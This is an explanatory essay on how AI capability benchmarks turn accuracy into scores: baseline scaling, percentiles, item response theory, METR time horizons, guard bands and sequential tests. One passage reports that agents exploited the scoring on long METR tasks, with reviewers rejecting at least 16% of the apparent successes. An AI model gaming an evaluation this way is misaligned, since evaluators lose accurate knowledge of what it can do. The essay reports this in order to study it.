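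Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses a more elaborate rule of this type, based on the number of actions a system takes to complete each level of a game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula as

level score = min((*h*/*n*)², 1.15),

where *n* is the system's number of actions and *h* is the median for people who completed the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25. If the baseline is 100 actions, a system reaches the cap at 93 and gains nothing by finishing in 50. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has a weight of 1/3, which limits how much a system can earn from easy levels.

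Squaring the ratio makes the score harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra could have scored 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline but leaving the last levels of many games unfinished.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, originally used the second-best player as its baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. It found that luck affected this baseline, because in at least one level an early choice without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. The 100% cap also meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not score 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that switching to the median player and a 115% cap raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

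Even the new baseline reflects fairly successful players, because the median covers only people who completed a level. In the published data on 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A system that scores 100% has therefore done better than a typical member of the public.

### An S-curve centred on the cutoff

The logistic S-curve spreads the jump at a cutoff over a range of accuracies. Centred on 85% with a width of *s* = 0.05, it gives Model A 0.90 points and Model B 1.10. If the designers rescale the curve so that 100% accuracy earns full credit, the scores become 0.95 and 1.15.

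The unscaled curve rises by *A*/(4*s*) per unit of accuracy at its centre. With *s* = 0.05, one percentage point there adds 0.10 points of credit, five times as much as under the straight line, so chance errors also have a larger effect. For a system with a true accuracy of exactly 85%, luck on a 400-item test gives the credit a standard deviation of 0.17 points with this curve, compared with 0.04 for the straight line and 1.00 for a single step. A narrower curve with *s* = 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.59, so it removes less than half of the step's instability.

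The S-curve also still depends on the designers' choice of centre. If they moved it from 85% to 80%, Model A's credit would rise from 0.90 to 1.38. Progress far below the centre still earns almost no credit, since a system that improves from 40% to 70% gains less than 0.1 points.

| Rule for a two-point allotment | Model A (84%) | Model B (86%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| Corrected for guessing, four options | 1.57 | 1.63 |
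| Corrected for guessing, two options | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| Scaled to a human average of 90% | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| Scaled to a human average of 80%, with a cap | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| S-curve centred on 85%, *s* = 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 compares a system with a sample of people on ten faculties, without allotting points to any of them. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed, which is worth ten points in the AGI score, separately from these faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

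Their protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should audit them. They should also vary in format and in how hard people find them.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools.
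3. Evaluators calculate an overall score on each faculty for every person and for the system. The profile shows what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each one.

The requirement to give people the same tools follows from a decision to rate whole systems, including any built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory.

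They describe how to read three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want to scrutinize that result further before drawing conclusions from it.

Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, one person in 1,024 would do so. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, one in 11 would. A system that met this standard would outperform at least half of people on each faculty, but a different half each time, and most people would still beat a system just above the median on at least one faculty. This reading is an all-of rule with ten tests, so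 a system at the 49th percentile on one faculty fails it.

The 99th percentile is also hard to estimate. A random sample of 100 adults has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the population. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

So far the framework includes only profiles of hypothetical systems. Five of the faculties (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition) lacked good tests, so Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 contest to design some.

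### How percentiles can restore the jump

If human scores on a test are normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a system with accuracy *a* outperforms a share

Φ((*a* − *μ*)/*σ*)

of people. This is another S-curve, but people's scores determine its centre and width. The narrower the spread of human scores, the closer the curve comes to a single step.

Suppose people average 85% on the 400-item test. The table shows the human percentiles Models A and B would reach, and the credit each would get if a scheme multiplied its percentile by the two-point allotment.

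| Standard deviation of human scores | Model A | Model B | Credit for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 42nd percentile | 58th percentile | 0.84 and 1.16 |
| 2 points | 31st percentile | 69th percentile | 0.62 and 1.38 |
| 1 point | 16th percentile | 84th percentile | 0.32 and 1.68 |

The models differ by the same eight answers in every row. When the human scores have a standard deviation of two points, those answers put the models 38 percentiles apart. Chance error is magnified in the same way, so one standard error either side of Model B's 86% covers the range from the 36th percentile to the 91st. Luck could also account for much of the spread among the people, so their ranking may be weak evidence of who is better.

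Far above the human average, by contrast, large reductions in error barely change the percentile. With a standard deviation of five points, a system at 95% is at about the 98th percentile and one at 99% is just above the 99th, although the second makes only a fifth as many errors. A percentile profile is therefore a poor way to track a system that already outperforms nearly everyone.

Percentiles also depend on the comparison group. In *Comparing Age and Grade Based Norms on the Woodcock-Johnson III Normative Update*, Harrison (2019) converted fourteen raw scores from a widely used set of ability tests to percentiles twice, once against people aged 18 to 29 and once against people in grades 13 to 17, the years of higher education. The percentiles were significantly lower against the students, and the gap widened as the raw scores fell.

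### The W score and the Relative Proficiency Index

The Woodcock-Johnson tests, published by Riverside Insights, also report how well a person is likely to do on actual tasks. The publisher's *WJ IV- Age and Grade Equivalents vs. Standard Scores and Percentile Ranks* warns that a percentile does not indicate proficiency and refers users to the Relative Proficiency Index (RPI) instead.

The RPI starts from the W score, which Richard Woodcock and a colleague introduced in 1971. It uses a simple form of item response theory, so abilities and item difficulties share one scale. If *θ* is ability in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success on an item of average difficulty, then

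*W* = 500 + (20 / ln 9) × *θ*.

A W score of 500 is roughly the average for a ten-year-old. The scale's unusual multiplier produces round numbers. A person has a 50% chance of success on an item whose difficulty equals their W score, 75% on an item 10 points easier and 90% on one 20 points easier.

The RPI predicts a person's success on tasks that typical peers perform with 90% proficiency. If *d* is the person's W score minus the peers' average,

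RPI = 1 / (1 + 9^(−(1 + *d*/20))).

*Relative Proficiency*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of someone with a W score of 460 whose peers average 500. Here *d* is −40, and the RPI is 10%, which psychologists write as 10/90.

In the running example, suppose all 400 items are equally difficult and a typical adult gets 85% right. The adult's odds of success are 5.67 to 1, while Model A's are 5.25 to 1 and Model B's are 6.14 to 1. Model A is therefore about 0.7 W points below the adult, with an RPI of 89/90, and Model B is about 0.7 points above, with an RPI of 91/90. These figures do not depend on how much people's scores vary. Even if the models were at the 31st and 69th percentiles, the RPI would show that they do almost equally well on the same tasks.

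The W score also gives more credit for a gain of two percentage points near the top of the scale. On equally difficult items, improving from 84% to 86% adds 1.4 W points, while improving from 96% to 98% adds 6.5.

The RPI levels off for strong performers. Someone 50 W points above their peers has an RPI of 99.95%, hardly different from that of someone 30 points above. *Relative Proficiency* suggests instead asking how well typical peers would do on tasks that the stronger person performs with 90% proficiency. If that person is 50 points ahead, typical peers would have only a 3.6% chance of success. This reversed index could describe AI systems that far outperform people, if the test included items hard enough to measure them.

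Dividing a continuous score into labelled levels can reintroduce discrete steps. Riverside Insights' *Woodcock-Johnson IV Standard Score and Relative Proficiency Index (RPI) Interpretation Charts* converts W differences into levels of language proficiency. A difference of −6 counts as "fluent" and one of −7 as "limited to fluent", although the corresponding success rates are only about two percentage points apart.

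A more serious problem for AI is that the prediction assumes items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. If different items are hard for a language model than for people, its overall W score will poorly predict its success on a particular task, even if the count of its correct answers is accurate.

### What each measure requires

| Measure | Human results | Item difficulties |
|---|---|---|
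| Straight line | None | No |
| Correction for guessing | None, but the number of options | No |
| Baseline scaling | An average | No |
| S-curve | None, unless people's scores set the centre or width | No |
| Percentile | The whole distribution | No |
| W score | Enough to place people on the scale, if 500 is to keep its usual meaning | Yes |
| RPI | The peers' average W score | Yes |

Estimating an average requires testing far fewer people than estimating a distribution. If human scores have a standard deviation of five points, testing 25 people gives an average with a standard error of one point, but almost no information about the 99th percentile. The current Woodcock-Johnson tests use results from 5,837 people aged 3 to over 90 (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025, *WJ V Technical Abstract*).

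Evaluators could already use baseline scaling on several tests in the AGI score, including SPACE, ClockBench and ToMBench, because human averages exist for them. For Raven's matrices, the scheme converts percentiles into tiers. Multiplying the average percentile by two points would give a system at the 89th percentile 1.78 points instead of one. W scores would require many more people to answer each question. The 20 students who took ToMBench divided the questions among themselves, which leaves too few answers to estimate how hard each question is.

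## Reading ability from a success curve

The W score puts people and test items on one scale of difficulty. AI evaluators can do the same with systems and tasks. They establish how hard each task is and fit a success curve, which shows how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get harder. They then report the difficulty at which that chance drops to a chosen level, called the response probability, which is usually 50%.

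Unlike accuracy, a well-fitted success curve doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard items, because extra easy items only add data at the easy end.

### Item response theory

Most of these methods come from item response theory. Its two-parameter logistic model gives the chance that a system answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is the slope. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is 82% with a slope of 1.5 but only 62% with a slope of 0.5.

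In the standard version, each item has its own difficulty and slope. As with the partial credit model, software estimates the difficulties, slopes and abilities together from a table of which systems got which items right. Only the difference between *θ* and *b* affects the predictions, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point for the scale.

The estimates also depend on which systems are in the table. Zhou and colleagues see this as a serious drawback for AI. The set of available models changes every few months, much faster than human populations do, and each new model can shift the results for all the others. Evaluators can avoid this by taking the difficulties from another source, such as a written rubric or the time people need for each task. They then need results from only one system, and they usually fit one slope for that system instead of one for each item.

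### ADeLe

Zhou and colleagues use rubrics in ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Their method has five steps:

1. They wrote 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three sample tasks per level.
2. They assembled 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and GPT-4o rated every question on every rubric.
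3. They ran 15 language models on the questions.
4. For each rubric, they grouped the questions by level. At level 3, for example, they kept only questions whose other demands were no higher than 3, so that failures would mostly reflect the demand in question.
5. They fitted a falling logistic curve to each model's success rates and read off the level at which it crossed 50%.

The levels are roughly logarithmic, so about one person in ten should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3 question, and so on. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 question-and-rubric pairs and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

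Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. It answered 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower this average to below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

To test whether the ratings have predictive value, the researchers trained a statistical model for each language model to predict which questions the language model would get right. They compared these statistical models with predictors that used the text of the questions. The table shows the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the language model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing would give 0.50.

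| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have the largest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks. Their predicted success rates on those benchmarks were also more realistic, differing from the actual rates by about four percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. But the prediction score for the strongest system, OpenAI's o1, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

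These results support the ratings more than they support the ability levels. The predictors used all 18 ratings, plus a measure of how easy each question is to guess, but not the ability levels read off at 50% success. A model's ability level of 4.3 for natural sciences could be a poor summary even if the ratings behind it are informative.

For a second version, Zhou and colleagues proposed rerating the hardest questions on a further scale from 5 to 10. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) reused 16 of the rubrics to choose small samples of questions that represent a whole benchmark. It predicted models' full scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, from 2% of the questions, with an average error of 2.9%.

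### Small changes in accuracy

Suppose that the 400-item test in the running example has 80 items at each level from 1 to 5, and that Models A and B both have a slope of 1.5. Model A's 84% then corresponds to an ability of 4.92, and Model B's 86% to 5.06. Each additional correct answer raises the ability estimate by a similar amount, about 0.02 levels.

Chance also adds little error to the ability estimate, with a standard error of about 0.11 levels on a test with this mix of levels. If a scheme gave two points for level 6 and proportionally less for lower levels, Model A would get 1.64 points and Model B 1.69.

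The result is much like straight-line credit but has a different meaning. Dropping the 80 easiest items would lower both models' accuracies by three or four percentage points but leave their expected abilities unchanged.

### The cutoff in the response probability

The evaluator still has to choose a success rate at which to read the curve. For a system with ability *θ* and slope *a*, the difficulty at which it succeeds with probability *q* is

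*b* = *θ* − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))/*a*.

At 50% the logarithm is zero and the reading is *θ*. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the reading is lower by ln(4)/*a*, or about 1.39/*a*. With a slope of 1.5, this is a drop of 0.92 levels. The drop is larger for a system with a shallower slope. The table adds Model C, which has an ability of 5.20 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Slope | Read at 50% | Read at 80% | Read at 95% |
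|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 4.92 | 3.99 | 2.96 |
| B | 1.5 | 5.06 | 4.14 | 3.10 |
| C | 1.0 | 5.20 | 3.81 | 2.26 |

Model C ranks first at a 50% threshold and last at 80%, because it does better than the others on hard tasks but makes more mistakes on easy ones. Its curve crosses Model B's at a success rate of about 60%, so which of the two ranks higher depends on whether the evaluator sets the threshold above or below that.

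Both orders are valid. Someone who can easily check the answers and discard the failures may care about the 50% reading, while someone who has to rely on every answer needs a reading at a much higher success rate. The bookmark method for setting exam pass marks involves the same choice.

Changing the response probability moves a rating gradually, but dividing the rating into levels brings back the jump, as with the W score. A scheme that awarded two points for "level 4 at 80% success" would give Model B both points and Model A, at 3.99, none.

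### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by the time a task takes people. Its 2026 task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve. In Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the formula is

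ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *α* and *β* are constants for that agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also succeed at some tasks well above its horizon, so the horizon is not the longest task it has finished.

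The curve uses the logarithm of time, so raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% divides the horizon by a factor rather than subtracting an amount from it. When GPT-5 came out, the forum user tdo (2025) collected METR's figures for several models in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 h 50 min | Under 20 min | Over 5.5 |
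| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |

xAI's Grok 4 had a longer horizon than o3 at 50% but not at 80%, a reversal like the one between Models C and B. For GPT-5, the ratio implies a *β* of about 0.57. If its success rate on tasks near its 50% horizon rose from 50% to 52%, that horizon would lengthen by about 10%, or 14 minutes. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

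The change of order between Grok 4 and o3 may be partly noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which gives each model its own slope, with a version that gives all models the same slope. The shared slope predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the models rank in the same order on both.

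Published 80% figures are scarcer for recent models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model, gives none. METR published a larger update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and GPT-5's ratio still holds, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours.

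### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index uses the two-parameter formula with whole benchmarks in place of items. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. The software estimates all of these together. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. For example, if one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, their scores on test 2 connect tests 1 and 3.

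Epoch AI sets its index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers have no meaning outside the index, whereas a time horizon is measured in ordinary units of time. However, as Nguyen and Fithian note, Epoch AI can include many kinds of benchmark without measuring how long people take on them.

The choice of response probability matters less here because the slopes vary by benchmark, not by model. Reading the curves at 80% instead of 50% can change which benchmark looks harder, but not which model looks more capable.

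Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 1.5 points of one another in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026. Each had a 90% confidence interval about six points wide, which equals roughly five months of progress at the recent rate. The interval for GPT-5.1, which scored close to the fixed point at 150, was only 2.3 points wide.

The overall index can hide the differences that an ability profile should show. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering. Astra scores 170 on mathematics. Separate indices like these are closer to a per-ability rating, although each needs enough benchmarks of its own.

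A high position on the scale also doesn't show that a model meets a particular standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

### Errors in the difficulty ratings

If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also double. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, because the people it hires start with little context. For 29% of the tasks, the times are expert estimates instead of measurements, often because too few people succeeded.

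Random errors in the difficulty ratings, by contrast, flatten the curve. Suppose the true difficulty of ADeLe's questions varies around the rated level with a standard deviation of 0.7 levels, so that some "level 4" questions are really closer to level 3 or 5. A true slope of 1.5 would then be measured as about 1.3. The 50% reading would hardly move, but the 80% reading would fall by about 0.16 levels, which is more than the gap between Models A and B.

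The time a task takes humans can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the flat region, a small gain in accuracy can produce a large gain in the horizon.

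Even tasks of similar length vary a lot in how hard they are for a model. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

### Too few hard tasks

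An evaluator can locate the 50% point reliably only if the test includes tasks both easier and harder than that point. For strong models, there are too few harder tasks. ADeLe has few questions at level 5, and the best of the 15 models still succeeded on many of them.

The curve then depends on assumptions about untested tasks. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial data point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. This makes little difference for a model whose success falls well below 50% within the tested range. But if a model gets 90% right at every level from 1 to 5, a maximum-likelihood fit with the artificial point gives it an ability of about 8.1. If the point were at level 10 instead, the same answers would give an ability of 5.8.

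METR has had the same difficulty. Cotra (2026), who works there, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task suite nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

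Long tasks also give agents more opportunities to exploit the scoring. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Counting these as successes would raise the hard end of the curve, where there is the least data to correct the error.

The November update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A work-week horizon on software tasks therefore can't stand in for a rating of judgment, even if the curve fits those tasks perfectly.

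### Curves that do not fall steadily

A logistic curve falls smoothly from one to zero, so it crosses 50% exactly once, but real success rates may cross it more than once. A model that scored 90%, 45%, 80%, 60% and 30% at levels 1 to 5 would cross 50% three times. The fitted curve would still give a single ability, which would hide the weakness at level 2. Plotting the success rates next to the curve would show it.

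Failures on very easy tasks have a disproportionate effect on the fitted curve. If a software fault makes an agent fail a few one-minute tasks, the curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall sharply even though the agent is as good as before on long tasks.

Guessing keeps the other end of the curve from reaching zero. With four options, a system that knows a third of the answers reaches 50% accuracy. If the slope is 1.5, this happens about 0.46 levels above the point where the system knows half the answers, so a reading that isn't corrected for guessing is too high by that amount. Mixing multiple-choice and open questions would make this error vary from level to level.

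### Data needs

| Method | Results needed | Other information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | One system on one test | A cutoff |
| Item response theory | Many systems on the same items | None about difficulty |
| ADeLe | One system on questions at many levels | A rating of every question on each rubric |
| Time horizon | One system, with several runs per task | The human time for every task |
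| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many systems on overlapping benchmarks | Two fixed reference scores |

The number of systems required can be an obstacle. Bean and colleagues describe one method that used item response theory with results from 319 models, and another that used more than 5,000 because about 300 seemed too few. Rubric ratings need no earlier results, so an evaluator can rate the questions in a new benchmark straight away and reuse those ratings for every later model.

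Measuring human completion times costs more, especially for tasks that take days, because METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Testing a new model on the finished suite takes at least one to two weeks, including checks for agents that exploited the scoring.

Hendrycks and colleagues want people to be able to check an ability by hand, which is harder with a success curve. With 40 examples spread evenly over five levels, the standard error for Models A and B would be about 0.35 levels, more than twice the gap between them, even if the tester already knows the slope. Someone would also have to rate the 40 examples. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a system succeeds 80% of the time at level 4 can skip the curve and test only with level 4 tasks.

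## Making a cutoff more stable

Some decisions have only two outcomes. A hospital either lets a system transcribe medical notes without a human check or doesn't, and a government office either buys a product or rejects it. A developer that has promised extra safeguards for any model with a certain hacking ability has to say whether its new model has that ability. These decisions need a cutoff, but evaluators can choose rules that make accidental flips between pass and fail rarer or less harmful.

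### Guard bands and confidence bounds

A guard band is a margin between the cutoff and the score that a system actually has to reach. Evaluators often set its width with a confidence bound. They work out what score a system with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would reach only 5% of the time, and require that score for a pass. On the 400-item test, such a system averages 340 right answers with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the requirement is

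340 + 1.645 × 7.1 ≈ 352,

or 88%, instead of 341. (The exact chance of reaching 352 is 5.1%, so a strict evaluator would ask for 353.)

| True accuracy | Pass probability, 341 needed | Pass probability, 352 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (Model A) | 0.27 | 0.015 |
| 85% | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 86% (Model B) | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 88% | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 90% | Over 0.99 | 0.92 |

A pass is now good evidence that a system's true accuracy is above 85%. But Model B, which should get the two points, gets them only about one time in seven. A system needs a true accuracy of about 89% to have an 80% chance of passing.

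The guard band also moves the unstable range instead of removing it. Two tests of Model A now disagree 3% of the time, down from 40%, but for a system with a true accuracy of 88%, disagreement rises from 8% to 50%.

### False passes and false fails

Engineers who inspect manufactured parts have the same problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also known as JCGM 106, is a standard reference on the science of measurement from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). According to the guide, a decision about a measurement right at a limit can have a 50% chance of being wrong, whichever way it goes. A guard band lowers the risk of one kind of error but raises the risk of the other.

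In one of the guide's examples, a manufacturer's resistors must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms, and about 90 in 100 are. The manufacturer measures each resistor and accepts only those that appear to be within 0.18 ohms of 1,500. Out of 100, it accepts 84, only one of which is faulty, but it rejects seven good ones.

The trade can be worse for an ability rating, because more of the systems may be close to the cutoff. In the earlier example of eleven models with true accuracies from 80% to 90%, a cutoff of 341 correct answers wrongly passes an average of 0.95 models and wrongly fails 0.49. With a cutoff of 352, the averages are 0.07 and 2.33. The average total rises from 1.4 mistakes to 2.4, so the guard band is worthwhile only if a false pass does much more harm than a false fail.

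If a false pass does *k* times as much harm as a false fail, an evaluator minimises expected harm by passing a system whenever the probability that it deserves to pass is above *k*/(*k* + 1). Requiring 95% therefore means treating a false pass as 19 times as bad. If it is three times as bad, the required probability is 75%, which takes about 345 correct answers. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the British accreditation body for laboratories, includes rules of this type, which accept an item only if the probability of a false acceptance is below a set maximum. OIML treats setting that maximum as a business or policy decision.

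Sometimes the margin belongs on the other side of the limit. In another OIML example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% where the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they issue a ticket only if the measured speed is 107 km/h or more. Similarly, if wrongly clearing a model is the worse mistake in a test for a dangerous ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, evaluators should clear the model only if it scores well below the cutoff.

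### An "undetermined" verdict

Evaluators can also withhold a verdict when a result falls within a margin on either side of the cutoff. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents whose behaviour varies between runs, compares a confidence interval for the agent's success rate with the required rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive". In an example with a requirement of 85%, the verdict is inconclusive for an agent whose interval starts at 78.9%. An agent that succeeds in 90% of 200 trials has an interval from 85.3% to 93.5%, so it passes.

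With a 5% margin on each side, a system passes the 400-item test with 352 or more correct answers and fails with 328 or fewer. Model A, with 336 correct, and Model B, with 344, are both undetermined.

| Model | Fail | Undetermined | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true accuracy 84%) | 15% | 83% | 1.5% |
| B (true accuracy 86%) | 1.5% | 85% | 14% |

For both models, the chance that one test results in a pass and another in a fail drops from about 40% to less than 0.5%. Two tests of Model B still give different verdicts 27% of the time, but these are nearly always "undetermined" and "pass".

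The scheme then needs a rule for how many points an undetermined ability earns. If it earns none, the undetermined verdict has the same effect as a guard band. Reporting the total as a range would be more informative. A system with 50 secure points and three undetermined abilities worth two points each would score 50 to 56. Someone who has to make a decision still needs a default. Kiwa, a testing company, sorts measurements into four outcomes but counts two as accepted and two as failed. It marks one of the two accepted outcomes with an asterisk to warn the customer that the result was close.

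### *Hall v. Florida*

American courts have faced this problem in death penalty cases. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people with intellectual disability. Florida's definition required an IQ of 70 (two standard deviations below the average) or lower. If a prisoner had scored 71 or more, the state's courts refused to consider any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, who was on death row for a 1978 murder, presented a score of 71.

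In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held this rule unconstitutional by a vote of 5 to 4. The majority explained that a person's score can vary with health, practice, the examiner and lucky guesses, so Florida was wrong to treat it as exact. A score of 71, for example, indicates a range from 66 to 76 with 95% confidence. The Court ruled that a prisoner whose score is within the test's margin of error must be allowed to present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about how well they cope with everyday life.

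This amounts to an undetermined verdict with a procedure for resolving it. An AI evaluator could similarly follow up a score of 86% by examining the system's mistakes or trying it on real work. Some states already used a fixed IQ cutoff of 75, which in effect gave prisoners a five-point guard band, and Hall did not challenge those rules.

The Court did not say how to combine several scores. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had five scores from 72 to 78, and the margin of error for the lowest reached down to 69. Lower courts considered the scores together with other evidence and found him intellectually disabled. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to consider how courts should assess several scores, but it dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), without setting a rule. The lower courts' decision stands, the Washington Examiner reports in *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will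 spare prisoner's life*.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected to relying on the bottom of the range for the lowest score, and suggested alternatives such as a composite score or the median. Combining scores can narrow the margin of error. If Smith's five scores had independent errors with a standard error of three points each, their average of 74.6 would have a 95% interval from about 72 to 77, which excludes 70. But the errors may not be independent. The justices in *Hall* had warned that a flawed test, or one given in a consistently flawed way, can produce similar wrong scores each time. Evaluators who average several runs of an AI benchmark have the same problem if every run uses the same badly written prompt.

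### How long a test must be

A longer test can resolve some undetermined results. Suppose an evaluator wants a system with true accuracy *p₀* to pass only 5% of the time and one with a higher true accuracy *p₁* to pass 80% of the time. Statisticians call this second figure the test's power. The number of items needed is about

*n* = [(1.645√(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + 0.84√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))) / (*p₁* − *p₀*)]².

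| True accuracy to distinguish from 85% | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 86% | 7,700 |
| 87% | 1,900 |
| 88% | 820 |
| 90% | 280 |

Halving the distance between a system's score and the cutoff roughly quadruples the number of items needed to classify it reliably. A 400-item test is enough for a system at 90%, but Model B would need about 7,700 items, 19 times as many. Few designers would write that many for one narrow ability worth two points. Rerunning the same items is no substitute for adding new ones, because it leaves the error from the choice of items unchanged.

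### Wald's sequential test

A sequential test adds items only while the result is unclear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s. To distinguish 86% from 85% with the same error rates, it works as follows:

1. The evaluator draws items in random order and keeps a running total that starts at zero.
2. Each right answer adds ln(0.86/0.85), or 0.0117. Each wrong answer adds ln(0.14/0.15), or −0.0690.
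3. If the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, the system passes.
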